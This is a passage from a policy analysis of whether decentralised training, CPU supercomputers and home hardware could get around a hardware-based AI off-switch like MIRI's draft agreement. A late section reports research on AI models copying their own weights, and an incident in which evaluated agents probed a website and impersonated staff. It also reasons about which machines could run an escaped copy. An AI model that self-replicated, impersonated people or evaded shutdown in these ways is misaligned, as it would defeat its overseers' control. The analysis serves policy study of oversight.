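Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. Its technical argument starts from the INTELLECT-1 training run, which used only basic compression. Stronger compression could allow a model eight times as large, and therefore about 64 times as much computation. Overlapping communication with training could allow another fourfold increase. Together these would bring a similar run to about 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, though nobody has tested all the methods together at that scale.

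Whether anyone could gather the machines is a separate matter. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that they were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs in December 2025. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks:

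- The volunteer project Folding@home reached 2.4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. In 100 days, that would provide about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, comparable with the previous generation of frontier models.
- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP.

Neither comparison strongly supports the idea that gaming cards could train a frontier model. Folding@home's computers each work on a separate piece of a simulation, so slow connections barely matter. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract enormous amounts of hardware, but its miners use specialised chips because those earn more per unit of electricity. The Covenant-72B training run also paid its participants, who contributed B200 data-centre accelerators. A network that pays for computation will probably attract more of these accelerators as it grows,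 and a regime could track them at the factory.

The rapid growth may not have continued either. If the largest run kept growing 20-fold a year, it would reach around 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026. Covenant-72B used about 5×10²³ FLOP, no more than the largest runs Epoch AI had counted the previous December.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the sceptical view and explains why chips in training normally have to update one another several times a second. Frontier companies can afford data centres, which are more efficient, so they have little reason to use gaming PCs. Those who can't afford them will train smaller models.

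Clark gives more weight to who gains access. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that, in his response to Epoch AI's analysis, he called decentralised training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the big companies take part in AI development. Despite its conclusion about the frontier, Epoch AI also worries that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres, and that the projects' models may not trail far behind as chips and training methods improve.

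For a regime as strict as MIRI's, whether consumer cards can reach 10²⁴ FLOP matters more than whether they can train a frontier model. Covenant-72B used about half that much compute, on data-centre chips. Pluralis-8B used about 1/32 of it, on a network of only about a hundred cards that ran for 40 days. A similar network of 1,300 cards could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days if it stayed as efficient, but no one has yet demonstrated that efficiency at that size.

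## Could CPUs train or run a frontier model?

Researchers in Japan and China have trained AI models on CPU-only supercomputers, and a server with two CPUs can run some very large models, though slowly. MIRI's draft would start to ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the fastest of these supercomputers, China's LineShine, could probably perform in about four days. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take LineShine nearly five years.

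### Why CPUs are slow at AI, and what matrix extensions change

A CPU core uses much of its silicon to run varied instructions quickly, with circuits that predict the next instructions and caches that keep data close by. A GPU has simpler cores and many more arithmetic units, which do the same operation on different numbers at once. AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers (matrices), which suits the GPU. According to Jon Peddie Research, an all-CPU machine gives up raw AI speed for flexibility.

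CPUs have long had vector instructions, which work on a row of numbers at a time. Multiplying two rows of 16 numbers pair by pair gives 16 products. A matrix extension, such as Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), can multiply every number in one row by every number in the other, which gives 256 products from the same 32 numbers. The gain in peak speed is less than sixteenfold because vector units can run several instructions at once. It is about fourfold on the LX2, the CPU in LineShine, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026).

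Intel added its version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), to its Xeon server CPUs in 2023. AMX raised the number of 8-bit operations per core per clock cycle from 256 to 2,048. AMD's server CPUs have had no equivalent, but in 2025 the two companies agreed on a common matrix extension for future chips.

Matrix extensions are also spreading outside servers. *SMEPilot* (2026) lists Apple's M4 family, two recent flagship phone chips from MediaTek and Qualcomm, and newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server CPU as supporting SME, Arm's matrix extension. A regulator therefore could not tell AI hardware from ordinary hardware by checking for a matrix extension.

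Matrix extensions also don't increase memory bandwidth. Nvidia's GH200 puts a CPU and a GPU in one package, and *SuperOffload* (2025) gives the CPU's memory bandwidth as 500 GB/s and the GPU's as 4,000 GB/s. The extensions therefore help much more with training and processing long prompts, where the chip uses each parameter many times after loading it, than with generating an answer for one user.

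### The Xeons that crossed the export limit

In August 2024, CSET published an analysis of AI-capable CPUs by Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Brian Love (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say*, 2024). They checked more than 900 AI chip products against the US export rule for AI chips.

Thirteen Intel Xeons appeared to need a licence under the expedited procedure that BIS created for fast gaming cards. Tesla's D1 and three versions of the Tachyum Prodigy might have needed a full licence. Neither chip is a typical server CPU. Tachyum, a start-up, has repeatedly delayed the Prodigy, and Tesla designed the D1 to train its driving software.

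CSET used the designer's own speed figure where there was one, as for the Prodigy and the D1. For most CPUs, it had to multiply operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's 64-core Xeon Platinum 8592+, for example, runs at about 2.9 billion cycles per second with all its cores boosted. At 2,048 operations per core per cycle, that comes to 380 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 3,040. Its silicon covers roughly 1,530 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2. Its TPP and performance density both fall within the lower tier of the export rule.

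The analysts also found a gap in the screening that BIS expected of chip factories. If a customer's design used high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and had more than 50 billion transistors, the factory had to investigate whether it was a controlled AI chip. Very few CPUs use HBM, so a fast CPU could avoid investigation no matter how many transistors it had.

### Should CPUs be exempt?

CSET did not recommend for or against exempting CPUs (a carve-out), but its analysis contains a reasonable case for each.

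One argument for an exemption is that Intel could easily avoid the control by disabling AMX in the Xeons it sells to China. It had already disabled a vector extension on its Alder Lake desktop CPUs, first in software and later by physically altering the chips. Another is that losing Chinese customers to domestic designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon could hurt Intel badly, since 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue came from China.

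The case against exempting CPUs is that running models on them can free accelerators for training. Alibaba Cloud was already advertising Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and Naver, a South Korean cloud provider, was moving some AI applications from Nvidia GPUs to Xeons.

If BIS kept the control, CSET wanted it to look at CPU design licences too. Most AI chips use their own instruction set (the specification of how software controls the chip), but nearly all CPUs rely on technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of the open RISC-V standard. A ban on selling finished CPUs would achieve little if Chinese companies could still license the technology they need to design their own.

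The rule's speed limits have not changed since then and still apply to CPUs, but screening has improved. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is a covered data-centre product unless, for example, a trusted packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. As a result, a large CPU without HBM should no longer go unnoticed.

Intel's CPUs have also moved further above the export-control threshold. The Xeon 6980P, released a month after CSET's analysis, has a TPP of 6,711 at its boost speed, high enough to require a full licence. At its base speed it would probably need only an expedited one. Congress has leaned towards exempting CPUs, at least from chip tracking, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act leaves them out.

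The feared loss of Chinese customers had not obviously happened by mid-2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*, reported that a shortage was pushing Chinese cloud and internet firms into long-term supply deals with Intel and AMD. These deals suggest that the commercial argument for an exemption is weaker than in 2024, because Intel can now sell every server CPU it makes. They don't prove that the rule is harmless, since they may be mostly for CPUs below the export limits.

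### How many Xeons would a training run need?

For training, AMX has an advantage over gaming cards that TPP doesn't reflect. AMX keeps its running totals in 32 bits without slowing down, while an RTX 5090 drops to half speed when it does the same. On 16-bit numbers with 32-bit totals, a Xeon 6980P therefore peaks at about 420 trillion FLOP/s at boost speed and 260 trillion at base speed, compared with about 200 trillion for the RTX 5090.

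A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need between 920 and 1,470 of these Xeons if they averaged 30 per cent of their peak for 100 days. At Intel's 2025 list price of $12,460, they would cost $11 million to $18 million before adding memory and servers. That is roughly what H100s for the same job would cost and several times as much as gaming cards. But the Xeons would have some practical advantages over gaming cards, since they go into ordinary servers with fast networking and up to 3,000 GB of memory each. The 30 per cent is a guess based on GPUs, because there seems to be no published training run of this size on Xeons.

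A training run on the scale of Grok 4's would need 460,000 to 740,000 top-end Xeons, costing $5.7 billion to $9.2 billion. That is more than Intel's whole data-centre and AI business took in during the first quarter of 2026 ($5.1 billion). Nobody could buy that many quietly, and a buyer with that much money would have little reason to choose them over accelerators.

### Fugaku and Sunway

The clearest example of a language model trained on CPUs is Fugaku-LLM. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) reports that a team from Japanese universities and companies trained the 13-billion-parameter model from scratch on 380 billion tokens. The team used 13,824 of the Fugaku supercomputer's roughly 159,000 nodes, each with one Fujitsu CPU. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3×10²² FLOP. That is three times the 10²² threshold above which MIRI's draft would require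 approval and monitoring, but only about 3% of the computation at which the ban begins.

Fujitsu's CPU has vector instructions but no matrix extension, so the team had to rewrite much of the software. They made matrix multiplication six times faster and communication between nodes three times faster. The finished model averaged 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese test of conversation, the best score at the time for an open model trained on original Japanese data. The team presented the project partly as a response to the worldwide shortage of GPUs, and an off-switch would also leave people short of GPUs.

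If all of Fugaku's nodes ran as fast as those used to train Fugaku-LLM, the team could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three times as long as that training took.

China's Sunway supercomputers use processors that combine a few management cores with hundreds of simple computing cores, so whether they count as CPUs is debatable. In a 2022 paper on a system called BaGuaLu, Chinese researchers reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters on a new Sunway machine at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They also showed that a model with 174 trillion parameters would fit on the machine. They were testing speed and size, and a full training run would have needed far more data and time. But at the reported speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than twelve days.

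### LineShine, the fastest supercomputer

LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, is much stronger evidence than either. It entered the TOP500 ranking in first place in June 2026 and is the first CPU-only machine to sustain more than 2×10¹⁸ operations per second on the ranking's main test, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It was still first in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

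The main technical account is *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* by Jack Dongarra (2026), one of the ranking's compilers. It describes the LX2 as a Chinese processor with 304 Arm cores, each with access to SME. The chip has 32 GB of HBM, which at about 4,000 GB/s is faster than an H100's memory, and 256 GB of slower memory. This design therefore narrows the gap between CPUs and accelerators in memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

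The LX2 peaks at 241 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 3,860, a quarter of an H100's. Dongarra's figure for 8-bit whole numbers is about four times as high and would raise the TPP to 7,680, about half an H100's. That would put the LX2 over the limit above which an American data-centre chip needs a full licence for export to China.

TOP500's core count implies 22,680 nodes with two LX2s each, so the whole machine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers or 22,000 on 8-bit ones. The table shows how long it would take to complete runs of several sizes with 16-bit numbers.

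| Training run | FLOP | At 30% of peak | At 10% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed ban starts here | 10²⁴ | 3.5 days | 11 days |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Roughly the scale of Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 4.8 years | 14 years |

The lower figure is included because nobody seems to have published how efficiently LineShine trains a large language model. Dongarra reports that LineShine's software can use more than 40 per cent of the matrix units' capacity in some calculations, but a full training run also involves communication and waiting.

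Other evidence also casts doubt on LineShine's AI performance. On a benchmark that allows low-precision arithmetic, it was only 3.6 times faster than on the main test. The three American machines that beat it on that benchmark, which all use accelerators, were 8.4 to 11.5 times faster than on the main test. Harold concludes in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* that China reached first place through scale and not through AI efficiency. The chip's power use is consistent with this, since an LX2 draws 690 watts, about as much as an H100, for a quarter to a half of the TPP.

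LineShine is also small next to the largest AI data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites Epoch AI's figure of about 2.1 million H100-equivalents for the two biggest sites together, which is roughly 100 to 200 times LineShine's capacity.

However, researchers have trained AI models on LineShine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training models that predict the forces between atoms, both on it and on a Chinese supercomputer with GPU-type accelerators. Dongarra also mentions weather models and a model that compresses satellite images. TechSpot, citing the Shenzhen team, says the machine is also used to train large language models, but there seems to be no public account of which ones.

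The builders argue that their design is better in principle than one that combines CPUs and GPUs. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* says that moving data between CPUs and GPUs adds overhead, that combined systems are hard to program and that much of their hardware sits idle. Some specialists outside China are at least interested in the idea. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a June 2026 paper by Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka called "Do We Still Need GPUs?".

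LineShine matters for an off-switch more as an exception to the usual assumptions about chip supply than as a rival to Colossus. Dongarra notes that the builders have not said who makes the LX2 or with what process. If the chips and their memory come from Chinese factories, inspectors at TSMC would never see them. A registry of GPUs and TPUs would also miss the LX2 because it is a CPU. However, the machine would exceed MIRI's limit on clusters several hundred times over, and a building that draws 42 megawatts would be hard to hide.

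### Running large models on server CPUs

The large memory of a server CPU is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. All 671 billion of DeepSeek-R1's parameters have to be in memory, but the model uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the CPU has to read about 37 GB per token instead of 671 GB.

In January 2025, Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, published a design for a computer that ran the full DeepSeek-R1 at 8-bit precision without a GPU. It had two AMD server CPUs and 768 GB of memory, cost about $6,000, and generated 6 to 8 tokens per second. The memory's theoretical bandwidth of about 920 GB/s would allow roughly 25 tokens per second, so the machine reached at most about a third of that speed.

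Adding one graphics card considerably speeds up a model running on CPUs. KTransformers, open-source software from researchers at Tsinghua University, keeps the model's many specialised sub-networks in the CPU's memory and uses the card to run the parts that process every token. In early 2025 its developers tested DeepSeek-R1 at 4-bit precision on a server with two 32-core Xeons and one RTX 4090 D. The model generated 11 tokens per second, or nearly 14 when it used fewer sub-networks for each token. Llama.cpp, the standard program for running models on ordinary computers, reached 4.5 tokens per second with the same CPUs.

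In the same test, software that made better use of AMX raised the speed of reading a prompt from 74 to 255 tokens per second. AMX cannot speed up writing the response to the same degree, because that depends on memory bandwidth.

CPUs are much slower at running models that use all their parameters for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 200 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so even a Xeon 6980P with its fastest memory could generate at most four tokens per second.

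Eleven tokens per second is faster than most people read and adds up to almost a million tokens per day. That would be enough for one user or an agent working around the clock, but hardly for a company with millions of customers. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025 and is now well behind it. A newer model would run at a similar speed on the same machine if it fitted in memory and used about as many parameters per token. However, reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which can take several minutes at this speed.

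The US export rule does not cover the Xeons or the RTX 4090 D in the Tsinghua test, because none of them is fast enough. Together they have about half the TPP of one H100, so MIRI's speed limit would not cover the server either.

### CPUs behind AI agents

CPUs also do a growing share of the work in data centres full of accelerators. When an AI agent writes a program, the model runs on accelerators, but the program usually runs on a CPU, along with the web browsers, databases and tests the agent uses. Training such agents with reinforcement learning takes a lot of CPU work, because a developer may run thousands of copies of a practice environment at once, such as a software project with a bug to fix, and score each attempt by running the project's tests.

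Chip companies say this has changed what their customers buy. According to Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in April 2026 that data centres had gone from about one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and were heading for equal numbers. Tom's Hardware's *'CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also attributed the demand for CPUs to inference. In March 2026, after 35 years of only licensing designs, Arm announced its own data-centre CPU for agents, with Meta and OpenAI among its first backers. Sims, in *It's not just memory anymore*, describes the chip as a bet on demand that Intel and AMD can't meet.

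All of these executives are selling CPUs, but delivery times and prices are broadly consistent with their claims. Tech Times reports that by May 2026 buyers were waiting eight to twelve weeks for AMD server CPUs and up to six months for some Xeons, instead of the usual one or two weeks, and that prices had risen by up to 20 per cent since March. Agents are only part of the reason. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Intel e AMD, carenza di CPU server*, relaying a Reuters report, says that chip factories were also near full capacity and that some customers had bought servers early because they feared a memory shortage.

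If agents need so many CPUs, an authority might try to slow dangerous AI work by restricting them. The shortage suggests this would have some effect. Supply is also fairly concentrated, since most server CPUs come from Intel, AMD and a few designers of Arm chips.

Restricting CPUs would be a poor control, though. Running a test suite or a browser doesn't require a matrix extension or a high TPP, so a list of AI-capable CPUs would miss most of the relevant chips. Arm's new CPU probably has a TPP of only about 1,000, well below the export limits. A developer who couldn't buy it could use older servers or rent ordinary ones from a cloud company. Restricting every server CPU would also restrict the computers that hospitals, banks and government offices depend on.

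Covering CPUs would also be unnecessary for stopping agents that run in data centres. An agent can't act without its model, so shutting down the accelerators that run the model stops the agent and leaves the CPUs free for other work. CPUs might be more useful to inspectors as evidence. If a declared facility had promised to only answer chatbot questions, it would need to explain why it had one CPU for every GPU and was running thousands of copies of the same coding exercise.

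## Could models that already exist keep running on home hardware?

Existing models could keep running on home hardware if their weights are public. A single RTX 5090 can run open-weight models that score about as well as the best closed models of roughly a year earlier, and about $40,000 of desktop computers can run a model with a trillion parameters. Shutting down data centres would stop the closed models but not copies of open-weight models on home machines, although a home machine generates far less text than a data centre.

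### Why running a model takes less hardware than training it

Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The model uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, at roughly two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 6.4×10¹³ FLOP. The computation used for training would be enough to generate about 90 billion such answers.

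An RTX 5090 could do the arithmetic for one of those answers in less than a second, but reading the parameters for every token would take longer. At 4 bits each, the 32 billion parameters used for each token take up 16 GB, so generating 1,000 tokens requires reading 16,000 GB. That would take about nine seconds at the card's full memory bandwidth, and the card's memory is far too small to hold the whole model anyway.

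The machine also has to store the KV cache, which holds its intermediate results for the conversation so far. Figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply that Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from April 2026, needs about 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 GB for a long coding session of 128,000 tokens. That is small next to the model itself, but K2.6 compresses its cache heavily, and a similar model with less compression would need more. On a 32 GB gaming card, a few extra gigabytes can be enough to stop a model from fitting.

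### How many cards or desktops does a model fill?

Each parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The table applies these sizes to Kimi K2.6 and to Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. The number of machines is calculated with 10 per cent extra memory for the cache and software.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | RTX 5090s (32 GB each) | Mac Studios (512 GB each) |
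|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 54 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 27 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 2,000 GB | 69 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 | 1,000 GB | 35 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 500 GB | 18 | 2 |

Storing parameters in fewer bits makes a model somewhat less accurate. The loss is usually small at 4 bits and grows quickly below that. But developers are now designing models to run in very little memory. UA.News' *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3.5 models for AI agents and PCs* describes a 74-billion-parameter model, released in October 2026, that Nvidia built to run agents on personal computers. If the "24GB" in its name is the memory it needs, the model averages at most 2.6 bits per parameter.

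Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it needs memory for all its parameters but reads only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model reads them all. At 4 bits, a dense model with 128 billion parameters takes up 64 GB, and a Mac Studio could generate at most 13 tokens per second with it. Kimi K2.6 is eight times larger but reads only about 16 GB per token, so the same memory bandwidth would allow about 51 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with a lot of fairly slow memory, such as large desktops, or servers with a gaming card added.

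### Measured speeds

Most published speeds for home machines come from enthusiasts or from companies with products to sell. In *Testing inference at all system scales*, Artificial Analysis promised independent tests of desktop systems for late 2026. There is also academic work, but it covers older models. For example, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on three gaming cards as a private alternative to cloud services for small businesses.

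The table below draws on five less formal tests. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* averages ten runs on one gaming card. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026) describes an always-on home server. Intelligibberish (2026) is a small blog that covers open-weight models. The start-up Axel Labs filmed its own demonstration for *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026). In December 2025, the engineer Jeff Geerling linked four Mac Studios and ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model the same size as K2.6.

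| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | one RTX 5090 | 52 | Hessling |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | one RTX 3090 | 112 | Intelligibberish |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | two RTX 5090s | 141 for each of eight simultaneous requests | owner of the home server |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | one RTX 4090, a server CPU and about 500 GB of memory | 79 | Axel Labs |
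| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | four Mac Studios | nearly 30 | Geerling |

Qwen 3.8 27B is probably among the strongest models that fit entirely on one consumer card in late 2026. Its predecessor in the first row used 20 GB of memory, and at that size the RTX 5090's bandwidth limits speed to about 90 tokens per second. Hessling reached 58 per cent of that. He had hoped for 85 to 120 tokens per second with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass, but he couldn't get it to work on this card. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* also reports severe bottlenecks caused by software. Home speeds could therefore rise considerably without new hardware.

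The DeepSeek result is the most surprising. Axel Labs reports 79 tokens per second without compressing the released weights any further. For GLM-5, a model of similar size, Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 6* (March 2026) predicted fewer than 10 tokens per second on a 24 GB card with 300 GB of ordinary memory, even at 2 bits per parameter. The CPU's memory can supply about 460 GB/s, so at 79 tokens per second the machine could read only about 6 GB from it per token. This is possible if the model uses few parameters per token or the software correctly predicts upcoming tokens. But the company tested only one request, for the code of a drawing, which is fairly predictable text. Someone else should repeat the test on harder work.

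The strongest open models are too large for most home hardware. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each could hold it, but there seems to be no careful published measurement of its speed on such a cluster.

### How far do home models trail the frontier?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on a general intelligence index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. On a test of graduate-level science, the Qwen model scored 71 per cent and o1 scored 75. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

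Newer figures suggest a lag towards the upper end of that range or beyond it. The data behind Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models include Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that fits on one graphics card at 4 bits. It came out in February 2026 and scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147. The margin of error is several points either way, so this is only a rough check.

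Larger open models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025. The gap depends on the skill. *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch AI, gives 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Private tests, which developers can't train for, have shown a gap almost twice as large as public tests have.

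Benchmarks also don't show whether people can do useful work with a model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Those models need far more memory than one card has, but a smaller model may match them later. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called that estimate conservative. This is one person's forecast, but it is consistent with the lags Epoch AI has measured.

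### One copy compared with thousands

If a data-centre shutdown were announced in advance, people who relied on closed models could download an open one first. A 500 GB model takes a little over two hours to download on a 500 Mbit/s connection.

But a few home copies can't replace a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 when the requests are fairly short. That is about 14,000 times as fast as Geerling's cluster. The rack gets this speed partly from batching, which means processing many users' requests together. In the simplest version of the calculation, its total output keeps rising until about 870 people share it.

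At 30 tokens per second, a desktop cluster writes about 2.6 million tokens in 24 hours. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about one million output tokens a day, so the cluster could supply two or three of them. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million from Kimi K2.6, about ten times the cluster's daily output. The cluster could produce more by handling several requests at once, but not thousands of times more.

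The comparison changes if millions of people run small models. Epoch AI puts the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. If 100 to 300 million gaming GPUs are in use and the average one matches an RTX 3060's 360 GB/s, their combined bandwidth is 36 to 108 million terabytes per second. Data centres would still produce far more text from the same bandwidth because they process many requests at once, and the typical gaming card can't hold a model much above 20 billion parameters. But ordinary use of AI could continue on a large scale without data centres. The home server with two RTX 5090s generated 2.25 million tokens in one day while running the model for only about 3.8 hours.

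How much it matters if existing models keep running on home hardware depends on the danger. A criminal may need only one copy. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet distributed into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An off-switch that left GLM-5.3 running on private machines would do little to stop criminals from using it this way.

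Automated AI research, by contrast, would need many copies working at once and large amounts of computing power for experiments and training. Closing the data centres would remove most of both. Current models also aren't adequate substitutes for a researcher. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on its staff's real tasks. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two highest scorers on the ECI, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Models that run on home hardware are weaker than these.

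Small clusters of data-centre chips may be a larger gap than home hardware. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and their 1,280 GB of memory could hold Kimi K2.6 at 8 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100s have about 1/23 of the GB200 rack's peak speed, comparing 8-bit arithmetic on the H100s with 4-bit on the rack. If their output fell in proportion, they would generate very roughly 17,000 tokens per second, enough for about 500 people at once, so a small company could legally run hundreds of copies of a capable model.

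### Could an AI system copy itself to ordinary machines?

An off-switch might also have to deal with an AI system that spreads without its developer's permission. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent, but the models already had access to their own weights and to a suitable machine. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench evaluation, published in 2025, covered more of the skills a model would need to spread. The models it tested could do many of the steps separately, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

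These results are too old to be reassuring about the models of late 2026. Since then, agents have also acted outside the bounds of their tests. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 agents in another company's evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff. They obtained no private data, and the incident doesn't show that they could have copied themselves.

Memory would limit which computers could run a copy. Companies don't publish the size of their closed models, but one with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and a typical gaming PC has well under 100 GB of memory. Splitting the model between many homes is possible but slow, because every token has to pass through each machine in turn. Petals, a volunteer project that does this with open models, reports up to six tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Small models could run on millions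 of home computers, but they are the least capable.

A large model would run much better on a server with plenty of ordinary memory. Companies everywhere have such servers, which can run mixture-of-experts models slowly on their CPUs alone. Shutting down only accelerators would leave these servers running, so in this scenario, omitting CPU servers from a hardware list probably matters more than omitting gaming cards. Shutting down accelerators would still greatly reduce how many copies of the model could run and how fast they worked, which might give defenders time to find them.

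### What MIRI's draft leaves running

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that its framework "focuses on preventing training" and that controls on inference would require more invasive measures. This focus is partly deliberate, so that people can keep the benefits of existing models that are safe. The proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would also come too late for several open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were each trained with more than four times that much compute, and anyone can download them.

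The drafters argue that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They say the same of a model that could automate much of AI development, because it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for restrictions on hardware.

This position is coherent, but it depends on an agreement being in place before such a model's weights become public. Barnett and Scher expect that companies will probably release highly capable open models if regulation is light.

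## How quickly would the line have to move?

MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which is about 38 RTX 5090s. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, one RTX 5090 could do what those 38 can do today after about 3.3 years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the highest of the main estimates, that would take less than eleven months. Both times are probably too short, because one card has too little memory and small training runs seem to gain less from better methods. But the limit would weaken long before one card was enough.

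### How fast does the computation needed fall?

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although cleaner training data also contributes to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Its rate of 3x a year comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023.

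Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Ho, describes two ways to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls. Researchers can pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and measure the slope. Or they can fit a statistical model of computation, ability and release date to many AI models at once. Both methods lack data because outsiders often don't know how much computation a company used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated 6x a year using a statistical model. A check using slopes gave a median of about 10x, but individual results ranged from 2x to 400x.

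Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, found much faster progress on a narrower question in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each result was 60x. Catching up can be easier than leading because followers can train on text generated by the leading model.

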